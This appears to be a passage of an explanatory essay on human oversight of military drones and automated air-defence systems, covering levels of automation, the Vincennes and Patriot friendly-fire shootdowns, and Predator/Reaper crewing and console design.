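# Human oversight of military drones and robots: operator consoles, supervised autonomy and staffing

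## What an operator's oversight consists of

Military drones and ground robots are vehicles with no crew on board. Some carry only cameras, others carry weapons, and the cheapest armed drones are flying warheads. The operator is the person who steers, tasks or supervises the machine from a trench, a vehicle or a cabin on another continent. The console is the set of screens, controls, alerts and software the operator uses to see and command the machine. Oversight here means the operator's ability to understand what the machine is doing, judge whether a use of force is right, and stop it if it is not.

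For a long time, one crew usually steered one aircraft. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, recall that military leaders in the 1980s were content with the extra intelligence the first drones gave them. The number of people per aircraft became an issue once drones were routine. A Pentagon roadmap for 2005 to 2030 then called for research into when a single pilot might control several aircraft at once. Two terms come from this line of work. The operator-to-vehicle ratio is the number of people needed to operate a given number of vehicles, and fan-out is the estimated number of vehicles one operator can handle at once.

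### One strike under different kinds of control

Under direct control, the operator steers the drone continuously with a joystick or handheld controller while watching video from its camera. For example, an operator in a cellar might fly a small drone with an explosive charge to a road ten kilometres away, where the enemy moves supplies by truck. She finds a truck, decides that it is military and flies the drone into it. She can turn away until the last second, but one aircraft takes all her attention, and the attack fails if she loses the video link.

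Under supervised autonomy, the operator sets a goal, watches the machine carry it out, and can intervene. For example, she draws a search area on a map and the drone flies there by itself, holding its height and following the road. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists the supervisor's five jobs, usually done in this order: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. An operator who plans and instructs poorly has to monitor and intervene more later.

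Porat and colleagues borrow a model that describes the same change as a move outward through three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the middle one guides it along a route and away from threats, and the outermost covers the mission and the payload (the camera or weapon on board). The innermost loop demands so much attention that an operator with several aircraft has to leave flight and navigation to software and stay mostly in the outermost loop. Watching for faults is part of all three loops.

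A drone that flies itself may still need a person's permission to attack, so a separate set of terms describes who decides on the use of force. With a human in the loop, the drone's software marks a truck on the operator's screen, and the drone circles until she approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks the marked truck unless she stops it. With a human out of the loop, she launches the drone into a search area, and it selects and strikes a truck without further input from her.

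Official usage is looser than this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, applies "in the loop" to any weapon that engages only targets a person has selected, including fire-and-forget missiles. Suppose the operator marks the truck from two kilometres away, and terminal guidance software then steers the drone onto it for the last part of the flight without her input. The strike still counts as in the loop, even if the link drops a moment later and a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the truck.

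In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch classed a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person has no effective role. US policy, by contrast, uses the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads this as a standard that a person can meet by assessing the surroundings and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. The loop terms are therefore a poor guide to what an operator can do at the moment of a strike.

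### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Operator consoles implement approval and veto as two rules. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it proceeds unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. If the machine proposes to attack a truck and the operator does nothing because she is looking at another screen, it will hold fire under the first rule but attack under the second once the time runs out.

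The difference between consent and exception grows with the number of machines. Suppose four drones each mark a target at the same moment, the operator needs fifteen seconds to judge each one, and the veto period is thirty seconds. She can judge only two in that time. Under exception, the other two attacks go ahead without review, while under consent, the other two drones keep circling and may lose their targets. A military that fears missed targets more than mistaken strikes has a reason to prefer exception, and a strong one when the targets are incoming missiles. But exception does not necessarily improve the operator's performance. In one simulator experiment, which Porat and colleagues summarise, operators did better with consent than with either exception or manual control.

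Both rules are levels on a ten-level scale of automation. The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT review of remote-controlled vehicles for underwater search and recovery. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases the version that Chen and colleagues print, and the right-hand column applies each level to the imagined strike.

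| Level | The computer's part | The strike on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator searches the video and flies the attack herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software outlines every vehicle in view |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software outlines three likely military trucks |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software outlines one truck; the operator flies the attack |
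| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses a key and the drone attacks |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone attacks after thirty seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | She receives a report of the strike |
| 8 | Informs the person only on request | She learns of the strike if she queries the drone |
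| 9 | Informs the person only if its own program calls for it | She may never learn of the strike |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone accepts no instruction from her |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. From level 7 upward the operator has no part in the decision to attack.

A single number can mislead, though, because a strike involves more than one decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the imagined strike, the software may search the road and classify the vehicles on its own, with only the selection at level 5. The operator can then veto the choice, but it rests on an analysis she did not make. If the software has mistaken an ambulance for a supply truck, she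 can catch the error only by noticing it in the image on the screen.

Automating some tasks can also help the operator control others, so the scale is not a straight exchange of human control for automation. Software that holds the drone steady, for example, leaves the operator more attention for the truck. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that participants in a laboratory control task had a lower workload and understood the situation better when the machine chose among the options, although performance improved only slightly. When people and the machine generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either generated them alone. The task involved no weapon, but the result counts against any simple rule that more human participation is better.

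### What supervision demands of a person

Four terms from the psychology of work recur in the research on operators.

Workload is the demand that tasks make on an operator's attention. Researchers measure it by asking operators to rate it, watching how they behave, or recording body signals such as heart rate. Both too much and too little workload cause problems. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of automated jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A drone supervisor can go from having very little to do to being overloaded in the time it takes four machines to find a target.

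Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator may see a truck but not realize that it is carrying wounded soldiers or that it will reach a village within a minute. Switching between video feeds reduces situation awareness because the operator has to rebuild it each time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. An operator shows it when she approves a strike on a truck that the software has marked, even though it has a red cross on its roof, or when she overlooks a vehicle because the software has not outlined it. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues review, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

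People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from the classic experiments on this effect that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote a five-page paper about chemical and power plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It reports no experiment of her own, but it is still one of the clearest accounts of why a supervisor's job can be harder than the manual job it replaces.

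"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set of tasks with little support. The two most important are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. A takeover happens when something has gone wrong, so it calls for unusual actions, and the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. Knowledge also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. They learn it properly only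 by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators, she observed, would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to step in at once has no such preparation and acts on minimal information. A drone operator is in the same position when an alert comes from the ninth of twelve aircraft, over a road the operator has not looked at for twenty minutes.

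People cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to detect faults, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. The most serious difficulty arises when a computer is installed because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, since nobody can then check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

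Her remedies add expense or slow the system down. Operators could take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even where these are technically inferior. She saw no role for the operator in failures that develop within seconds. She argued that automatic protection must handle these reliably, and that if it cannot and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

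The argument has limits. Bainbridge cites simulator work in which an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit, while manual control was better for a single simple task. Automation therefore seems to help when the workload is high, as it is for an operator with many drones. But weapons add a difficulty that the plants she discussed did not have. A failing plant eventually shows an abnormal temperature or pressure, whereas a drone about to hit an ambulance may be working perfectly, with every indicator on the console normal.

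### Four questions and five pressures

How much oversight an operator had in a particular case depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What could the operator see? This covers the sensor picture and also what the console showed of the machine's own state and intentions.
2. How much time was there? What counts is the time left for judgement after the operator had noticed the alert and worked out which machine it concerned.
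3. Could the operator intervene? A veto needs a control that works, a link that carries the command and a weapon that can still break off.
4. Could the operator tell that the machine was wrong? That takes some source of information other than the machine's own conclusion.

An operator's oversight depends on the information she has, the time she has to act and her means of intervening, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. An operator with a working stop button and a full minute to use it will not press it if everything her screen shows is consistent with the machine's mistaken judgment.

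Armed forces have serious reasons for accepting less oversight. Five pressures push them that way.

- Speed of attack: engagements can outrun human assessment, and the Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) quotes a US Air Force secretary who wanted algorithms to shorten the path from finding a target to striking it.
- Jammed links: an enemy who blocks the radio signal cuts the operator off, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives operations with degraded or absent communications as the expected use of autonomous weapons.
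- Danger to operators: people who steer machines from near the front are within reach of enemy fire, and a machine that needs less steering lets them stay further back.
- Shortage of people: the demand for trained drone operators exceeds the supply, as Porat and colleagues note.
- Cost: fewer operators mean lower spending on pay and training.

These pressures do not all justify the same thing. When jamming has cut the link, an operator cannot closely supervise the strike and must either let the drone finish the attack alone or call it off. Closer supervision is still possible when staff or money is short, but someone has decided not to pay for it.

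The phrase "human-machine teaming" blurs this distinction because people use it in two senses. In engineering research it means a way of designing systems, which succeeds when the person understands the machine better. Chen and colleagues describe a school of thought that centres design on the exchange between operator and automation, and borrows from human teams the idea of common ground, the knowledge that partners share about a task. In one study from that school, operators explored more efficiently and had a more accurate idea of what the robots could do when a software go-between helped them plan and supervised the less capable robots for them.

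In defence policy, "human–machine teaming" often means doing more with fewer people. The Atlantic Council offers teaming as an answer to complex threats and "insufficient resources". Its standard example is one pilot directing a handful of cheap uncrewed aircraft. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, from the London defence institute RUSI, presents it partly as a way to get cheaper forces whose loss Britain and the United States can accept. Both also stress human judgement, and the Atlantic Council counts the interface among the four elements of a team. But a programme can halve its crews and call the result teaming without doing any of the design work that engineers mean by the word.

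## Air-defence consoles: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Air-defence crews supervised automated weapons long before anyone tried to run several drones at once. Aegis is the US Navy's system of radar, computers and missiles for protecting ships, and Patriot is the Army's equivalent on land. Each has a mode in which it fires unless a person stops it. In 1988 an Aegis crew destroyed an airliner even though the ship's computers held correct data about it. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after the computers reported missiles that did not exist.

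### A climbing airliner that the crew thought was descending

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iranian fighters. About seven minutes later, two of the cruiser's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses on tape, so he could compare what the consoles displayed with what the crew remembered seeing.

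The ship's captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every ship and aircraft as a symbol on a map, with a line for its course and speed, and operators could attach a short label to any symbol. The large screens could not display altitude. An operator had to select the aircraft at his own console and read its altitude from a small readout that also listed course, speed, range and other data. Rogers did not normally use his readout. He left that to operators who, he said, were better trained in it, and kept his own display focused on the gunboats.

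The first mistake concerned the aircraft's identity. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query and reads the coded reply. Only military aircraft reply in the code called Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft can reply in Mode III. The airliner replied in Mode III throughout its flight. But the ship's identification supervisor had selected the airliner on a separate IFF indicator as it left Bandar Abbas, and he kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew away, the zone from which that indicator picked up replies stayed over the airfield until somebody moved it by hand. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the indicator had probably picked up a Mode II reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

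The supervisor announced a possible F-14 fighter, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen. The ship's main computers never held a Mode II reply for this aircraft, but from then on everyone who looked at the screen saw one man's guess displayed alongside the radar data.

The table follows the next few minutes, with the altitude from the ship's tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | In the control room |
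|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | not given | An operator marks the new aircraft as unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The crew have an airline timetable, but the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The crew tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
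| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire, because the aircraft is emitting no fighter radar |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Shortly afterwards an operator starts reporting a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the launcher |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

As the aircraft climbed, members of the crew repeatedly warned it by radio, giving its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The pilot did not answer. Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with the take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency.

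When the aircraft was about fifteen miles away, the operator who passed air reports to the command team began to call out a falling altitude. Rogers's principal adviser on air threats repeated this to Rogers without checking the readout on the console in front of him. The adviser testified that he had worked with these men, knew them to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

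The reason the operator reported a descent is still in dispute. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man who is sure an attack is under way may unconsciously reject data that do not fit. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range with altitude, or that listeners had mistaken his ranges for altitudes. Some of the testimony was certainly mistaken. Several men remembered 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

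The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation, which puts more of the blame on the software. Vincennes had first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. The computers then adopted the number that the frigate USS Sides was using for it, and reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a slightly different fault, in which two aircraft shared one number at the same time. His own timeline partly supports the software explanation. At 06:52 an operator called up track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, and crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as about 450 knots, when it was actually 380. On either explanation, the adviser could have caught the error by selecting the symbol that was approaching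 the ship and reading its altitude.

Whether correct altitude reports would have saved the aircraft is less clear, and the senior officers who reviewed the case in the U.S. Department of Defense report disagreed. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was closing at five or six miles a minute and had answered no warning, and a climbing fighter nine miles away could still have attacked. Rogers also knew that waiting could be dangerous, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. Under the revised rules of engagement, commanders did not have to be shot at before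 responding.

On board Sides, eighteen miles away, two men thought the aircraft was an airliner, and the captain judged that it was not a threat. He had similar radar data but was not in a gun battle. The comparison is not entirely fair to Rogers, since the aircraft was not flying towards Sides, but it suggests that people with attention to spare could judge the aircraft correctly from the data. Rogers learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats, a jammed gun and a hard turn at 30 knots that threw books and equipment to the control-room floor.

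Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screen and making the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted the air adviser relieved of his second job as a radio talker. Crowe asked for the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and for a way to separate crucial information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, but no disciplinary action. An altitude display would have dealt with the second mistake but not the first, because the label "F-14" would still have appeared beside the correct altitude.

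### How the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a set of launchers and a control station. The computers classify each object the radar detects and, as MIT Technology Review describes, display the results as icons on a screen. The operators have no camera picture to compare with the icon. They can look at the object's position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, but the computers used largely the same data to classify it.

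*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after an operator approves (management by consent), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it (management by exception). In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

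The engagement rules in Patriot's automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and airliners, where classification is harder. Hawley calls the rules "brittle", meaning they could not handle ambiguous situations reliably. They also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Studies in which he took part found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use it.

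After the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept ballistic missiles, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down, and the Army left the war confident in the system. He described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, but it had little effect. The Army then gave Patriot crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

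### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* attributes the shooting to the aircraft being misidentified as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew therefore had grounds to think that their own battery was the target.

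Several things had to go wrong together. The Army had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so its criteria were broad enough for a Tornado descending towards its base to meet them. A working IFF reply would have marked the aircraft as friendly, but its IFF had failed, apparently through a loss of power. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had seemed normal to the aircrew. The battery's rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence, and the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that these rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The battery's crew were newly trained. They also had nobody to ask, because much of their communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf (FlightGlobal, 2004).

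For this reason British accounts describe the battery as "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off from other units, not necessarily that the machine fired by itself. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of automated action were probably enough to cause the loss. But according to CSET, in some of the 2003 incidents a Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This most likely describes the Tornado, since the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode. US Central Command's finding that the crew had fired in accordance with procedures and rules of engagement, reported in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), supports this reading. If it is correct, a human in the loop was asked for approval and gave it.

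The British Board of Inquiry listed eight factors that contributed to the shootdown, rather than treating it as one person's mistake. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* reprints the list. One factor is the Tornado's faulty IFF, and five concern how the Army had programmed, connected, trained and instructed the Patriot battery.

In another incident, the Patriot crew did not fire. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar, believing it belonged to an enemy missile battery. Nobody was hurt. The wrong track endangered friendly forces even without a launch, because the pilot was also armed and had just as little means of identifying the battery as its crew had of identifying the aircraft.

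After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. To prepare for an engagement, the officer directing the fight from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it approached the missile's supposed position. There was no missile there, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby and killed the pilot.

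The standby order was a human approval step added outside the software, and it depended on everyone remembering what the software would do next. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The crew had fired at what their screens showed as a ballistic missile, and he doubted they ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

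### Why nobody caught the errors

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in Iraq and found three shortfalls. The military IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army's way of operating Patriot did not suit the war, because the procedure was largely automatic and operators had learned to trust the software.

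The Board's figures show how badly the setting suited the circumstances. In 30 days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two wrongful launches amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but because there were so few real targets, they made up 18 per cent of all engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, an alert from even a very accurate classifier deserves more suspicion than its error rate suggests, but the crews had learned to trust the alerts.

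Their training had also become narrow. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". This supports Bainbridge's argument that unused skills decay. Hawley adds that instruction concentrated on getting crews certified for duty, which required them to carry out set drills correctly. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement. Normal personnel rotation then moved people on before they had become proficient. He argues that with such a crew, an automated system is in practice fully automated, even if the rules put a person in charge.

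The job itself makes this worse. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how anyone could keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that he expected the slow, poorly informed takeovers Bainbridge had described. He also thought simulators, one of her remedies, help less than one would hope, because the extreme situations in which a person must step in are the hardest to train for. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for a job like this.

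Hawley had predicted the failures eleven years earlier, so he had an interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board agreed with him about the crews' trust in the machine, and the Army's board agreed about the crews' training.

### The case for letting the machine fire

None of these critics wanted to abolish the automatic mode. A ballistic missile leaves very little time for approval. The Al Samoud, an Iraqi type, flies for only three to four minutes, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). A battery can use only part of that time, because it has to detect the missile first and hit it well before it lands. Suppose this leaves ninety seconds, and a crew needs fifteen seconds to check and approve each engagement. The crew can then engage six missiles, so if ten arrive together, four get through however good the crew's judgement is.

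The two errors also differ in severity. In the same slides, a missed missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. By those estimates, a commander should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. In 2003 crews also feared chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, with no damage or loss of life from any of the missiles.

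Hawley accepts the argument for automatic mode in what he calls a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once. Operators who insist on approving everything could then be overwhelmed, and in his view trusting the machine too little is also a failure. But Iraq fired nine missiles in thirty days, which was nothing like a saturation attack. The argument justifies switching to automatic mode when a salvo is likely, but not leaving it on for weeks with many friendly aircraft overhead.

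Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles does not help much either. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were under this restriction, which failed because the aircraft was misclassified as one. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time. The need for automatic fire and the risk of hitting friendly aircraft would then both be at their highest.

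### The same machine under the Army and the Navy

CSET's comparison shows that Aegis and Patriot offer similar choices. Operators of either can identify and engage targets by hand, have the computer pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire unless they halt it. An Aegis crew can divide the work more finely, switching on three automatic functions separately or together: IFF queries within a chosen area, the assignment of identities, and the removal of false tracks such as weather clutter. CSET lists a single automatic identification mode for Patriot. Hawley found that Patriot had too few places where a person could influence the result, and the Aegis arrangement comes closer to providing them.

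The larger difference, according to CSET, was in habit. The Army told its crews to fight in automatic mode by default, drilled them in quick reactions and, after 1991, could cite a success. Its operators came to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", an automation bias that extended across the institution.

Vincennes was a Navy ship, however, and its crew had no such bias. They trusted each other more than the computer, and checking the right readout would have corrected them. Giving Patriot crews more manual control might have saved the F/A-18, because the launch would then have needed a deliberate decision. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, if a person did approve that shot. More automation on Vincennes might have saved the airliner, since the computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing and had no record of a military IFF reply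 from it. But an operator had marked the aircraft as an assumed enemy within a minute of take-off, and a machine instructed to fire on such tracks as they closed in could also have hit it.

The four questions therefore have different answers on the ship and in the batteries. Rogers's team could see the correct data and could have held fire, but they had little time, and the most prominent screen did not display the figure they needed. The crew that shot down the Tornado could also have held fire, but they had no second source that could show the icon was wrong. In the F/A-18 case, the officer in charge did not realise he was deciding to fire. Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have prevented the first two shootdowns, and a better computer would not have prevented the first. The summary of the CSET study rightly concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias but that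 accidents remain possible.

### What the Army changed

The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had already improved Patriot's performance by changing its hardware, software and tactics. The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control, a repaired IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations in the field, took the most drastic step. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence, though ballistic missiles often leave no time to obtain it. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was luck that no more missiles came. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

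He thought the Army's most important change was to accept that the system could be wrong. The Army added another layer of supervision to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question a classification before accepting it. But it had not made the training much longer, and crews still moved on too early. In tests of new Patriot software, operators were still making the same kinds of mistake, especially when events did not go as scripted.

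The way the Pentagon buys weapons may be part of the explanation. Hawley complains that serious evaluation with real operators comes so late in a programme that no time or money is left for redesign. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents and software development, finds a similar gap between users and builders in an earlier Patriot failure. The system tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running for long periods without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

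*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names Aegis and Patriot among the forerunners of today's autonomous weapons. It argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and therefore recommends that weapons be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Certification might well have caught the missing altitude figure on the Aegis screens or the fact that Patriot's automatic mode was all-or-nothing. But the launcher order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was part of a procedure that commanders introduced during the war. And an inspector examining Patriot before 1984 would have seen a weapon whose crews were to leave the automatic mode off.

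## Predator and Reaper: many people for one aircraft

The crews of the US Air Force's MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, can watch live video of a target for hours, whereas air-defence crews judge a symbol on a screen within minutes. Analysts elsewhere watch the same video as the drone crews. Even so, the additional time, video and observers have not been enough to ensure good oversight.

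General Atomics builds both aircraft. The Reaper, which the company calls the Predator B, has a wingspan of 66 feet and can stay in the air for more than 30 hours. The crew flies it from a ground control station, a cabin of screens and levers that may be on another continent. Because the crew is on the ground, another can take over while the aircraft stays over its target.

### Who does what

Most military drones needed three operators per aircraft in 2014, when *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison) described the arrangement for the US Navy. One steered the aircraft from point to point and monitored its condition. Another worked the cameras and other sensors. The third, the mission commander, requested airspace, kept the other two informed and talked to the people the flight was meant to help.

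In an Air Force Predator crew, the pilot flies the aircraft and the sensor operator controls the cameras and the targeting laser. The third member, the mission intelligence coordinator, exchanges text messages with analysts elsewhere. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a coordinator who watched the same video from another room. The analysts belong to the Distributed Common Ground System, a worldwide network for sharing what drones and reconnaissance aircraft collect. Screeners are the analysts who interpret a drone's live video. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) also describes a central air command post in Qatar, and an air controller with the troops on the ground who relays messages between the drone crew and the ground commander.

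Long flights require more people because crews work in shifts. If an aircraft has to be overhead day and night, and each of the three seats needs a fresh person every eight hours, that takes nine people a day, not counting anyone needed for days off, training, screening or maintenance.

Many crew members may have little to do at any given moment. Sibley and colleagues point out that a drone circling a target on autopilot may need nothing from its pilot while the sensor operator moves the camera constantly between objects. A mapping flight needs almost nothing from anyone once it is airborne, but supporting troops under fire occupies the whole crew. The military assigned the same number of people to all these flights, largely because it worried about emergencies. The Navy researchers compared this unfavourably with the F/A-18E fighter, which has a crew of one and can fly a wider range of missions.

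### One lever with two functions

An accident on a border patrol shows how a console can prevent an operator from handling an emergency. On 25 April 2006, a U.S. Customs and Border Protection Predator B lost engine power at night and crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the flight from recorded data and interviews.

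The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. A General Atomics pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, he could fly from the agent's. Each console had a "condition lever", but what the lever did depended on whether that console was being used to fly the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
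|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, with the engine off | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, a position that would stop the engine if the pilot moved to that console without first moving the lever.

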